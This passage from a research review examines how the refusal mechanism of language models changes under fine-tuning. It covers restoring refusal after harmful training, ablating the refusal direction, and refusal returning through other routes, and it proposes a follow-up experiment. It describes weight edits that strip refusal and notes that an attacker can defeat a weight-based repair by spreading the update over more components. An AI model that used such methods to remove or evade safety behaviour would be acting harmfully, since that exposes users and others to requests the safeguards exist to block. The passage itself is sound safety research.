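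This result shows that the later layers could still turn the refusal direction into refusals. It does not prove that the whole mechanism survived, because adding the direction makes even an undamaged model refuse more. Whether the method works may also depend on how the model lost its safety. Lee and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into Llama-3.1-8B after harmful training and recovered little of its refusal behaviour, although replacing the full activations had worked.

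Editing the weights worked better. Removing the two strongest components of the fine-tuning update restored refusal to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models. But this undoes part of the training, so it is better evidence about the update than about what survived in the damaged model. The repair worked less well after longer training, and it failed completely when an attacker spread the update over more components.

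### Refusal without the old direction

The opposite experiment shows that refusal can return by a different route. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to remove or weaken the refusal direction. This lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then trained all the weights on general instructions. Only about 0.1 per cent of these had refusals as answers, but the refusal rate rose to 61 per cent.

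Training did not put the refusal direction back. It reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit in any experiment. It did change the weights along the refusal direction, but in a pattern almost perpendicular to the one the edit had removed.

Glass and colleagues suggest that refusal returned by a route that bypassed the edit, perhaps through circuits that already existed. They did not identify those circuits or test whether the old direction controlled the new refusals. They also did not train models that had never refused on the same data, so the speed of recovery can't show how much of the original mechanism remained. Reinforcement learning on other data left the refusal rate at only 7 per cent, so further training does not restore refusal by itself.

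A model can refuse even while the edit that disabled its old refusal direction is almost intact. Finding that the direction has moved or disappeared therefore does not prove that the model has lost the ability to refuse.

### Engaged and dormant training

None of the studies reviewed here compares these internal changes between training that engages refusal and training that does not. Du and colleagues measured drift during harmless training, while Tian and colleagues and Lee and colleagues examined models after harmful training. Their models, training settings and measures differ too much to compare their results. Wang and colleagues compared weight changes after training on requests likely to be refused and on ordinary requests, but did not examine what happened to the refusal direction. Budathoki and colleagues compared refusal directions, but varied the chat markers rather than how strongly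 the requests provoked refusal.

Researchers could start with the three copies from the opening experiment, trained on mathematics, ordinary requests and refusal-prone requests. They could train a probe on the original model, apply it unchanged to each copy, and then replace activations layer by layer. They would need to train the mathematics and ordinary-request copies long or aggressively enough to lose as much refusal as the refusal-prone copy. Otherwise, a larger internal change in the refusal-prone copy might only reflect its greater loss of refusal.

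Gradient theory predicts that the original activations will restore refusal more fully after training in which refusal stayed dormant, because the weights that read the refusal features will have changed less. Results from Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the difference could be small, because its upper layers could still produce refusals when given the original activations, even after harmful training that directly contradicted refusal.
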